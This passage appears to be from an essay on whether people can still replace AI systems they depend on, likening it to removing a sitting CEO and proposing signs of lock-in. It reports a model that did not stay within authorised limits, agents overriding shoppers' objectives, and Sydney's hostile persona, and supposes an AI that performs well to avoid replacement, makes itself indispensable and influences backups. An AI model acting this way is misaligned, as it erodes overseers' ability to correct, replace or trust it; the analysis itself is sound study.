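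In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI was therefore willing to reject its own new model despite strong competitive pressure. But the public did not yet rely on GPT-6.1 Astra, and customers still had GPT-6 Astra. The decision was like turning down a candidate for CEO, which is much easier than removing a sitting CEO.

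It also means that a customer who wanted to leave GPT-6 Astra could not count on OpenAI for a newer model. Even when a developer does have a successor ready, that successor is a good replacement for a model that is slow or expensive but does not help a customer who objects to the developer's prices or conduct.

If the old model has a hidden fault, the new one may well share it. Developers often reuse training data, methods and code, so the same mistake can affect several generations. Jedlička uses the term "foundational imprints" for early technical and policy choices that leave lasting traces in later models.

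Changing developers reduces this risk but does not remove it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, and these became part of developers' training data. A few lines of instructions could then make other companies' models behave similarly. For some faults, the only independent alternative may be people who can still do the work.

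### Dependence and the wish to stay

CEOs usually want to keep their jobs, and the bargaining model assumes that they act on that desire. People can come to depend on an AI system that has no such aim, just as a hospital depends on electricity. For this kind of dependence, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent backup systems, people who keep their expertise, and tested procedures for switching over.

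A system that acted to avoid replacement might produce good results partly in order to stay, so its record would be weaker evidence that people could trust it with more authority. It might also make itself hard to do without. Backups would still help, but people would need to consider whether the system had influenced the backups too.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they may still act against their users' wishes in other ways. Phelps and Ranson (2023) found that agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode the shopper's objectives in a simple shopping task. Both models are now old, and ignoring a shopper's wishes is very different from trying to avoid being replaced.

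Some AI systems might last even if nobody, including the systems themselves, wants them to. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that holds its own funds and keeps running after its owner has died. Nobody corrects it, and over time only behaviour that pays for its computing survives. An observer might conclude that the agent wants to continue, when the real cause is that agents without such behaviour have run out of money. A system's survival is therefore weak evidence about its aims.

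### Signs that replacement is becoming harder

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. These would show how much people delegate, but a company can delegate a great deal and still be able to switch. Better evidence that replacement was becoming harder would include the following:

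- Companies that practise moving a task to another developer's model, or back to people, take longer and spend more each time.
- An outage of the same length does more damage than it did a year earlier.
- Fewer customers leave after a serious public failure, even though a rival does better on their own tests.
- A developer raises its prices sharply and loses few customers.
- Developers postpone more retirements of old models because of protests, or for longer.
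- Fewer employees can do the work, or judge its quality, without AI.
- People review less of the code and fewer of the tests that an existing model writes for its successor.

The third sign corresponds to turnover-performance sensitivity and is ambiguous in the same way. Customers may stay after a failure because they cannot leave, or because they reasonably think the failure was a fluke. Practice moves avoid this ambiguity because a company learns how much money and effort a change would take without having to make it permanent.
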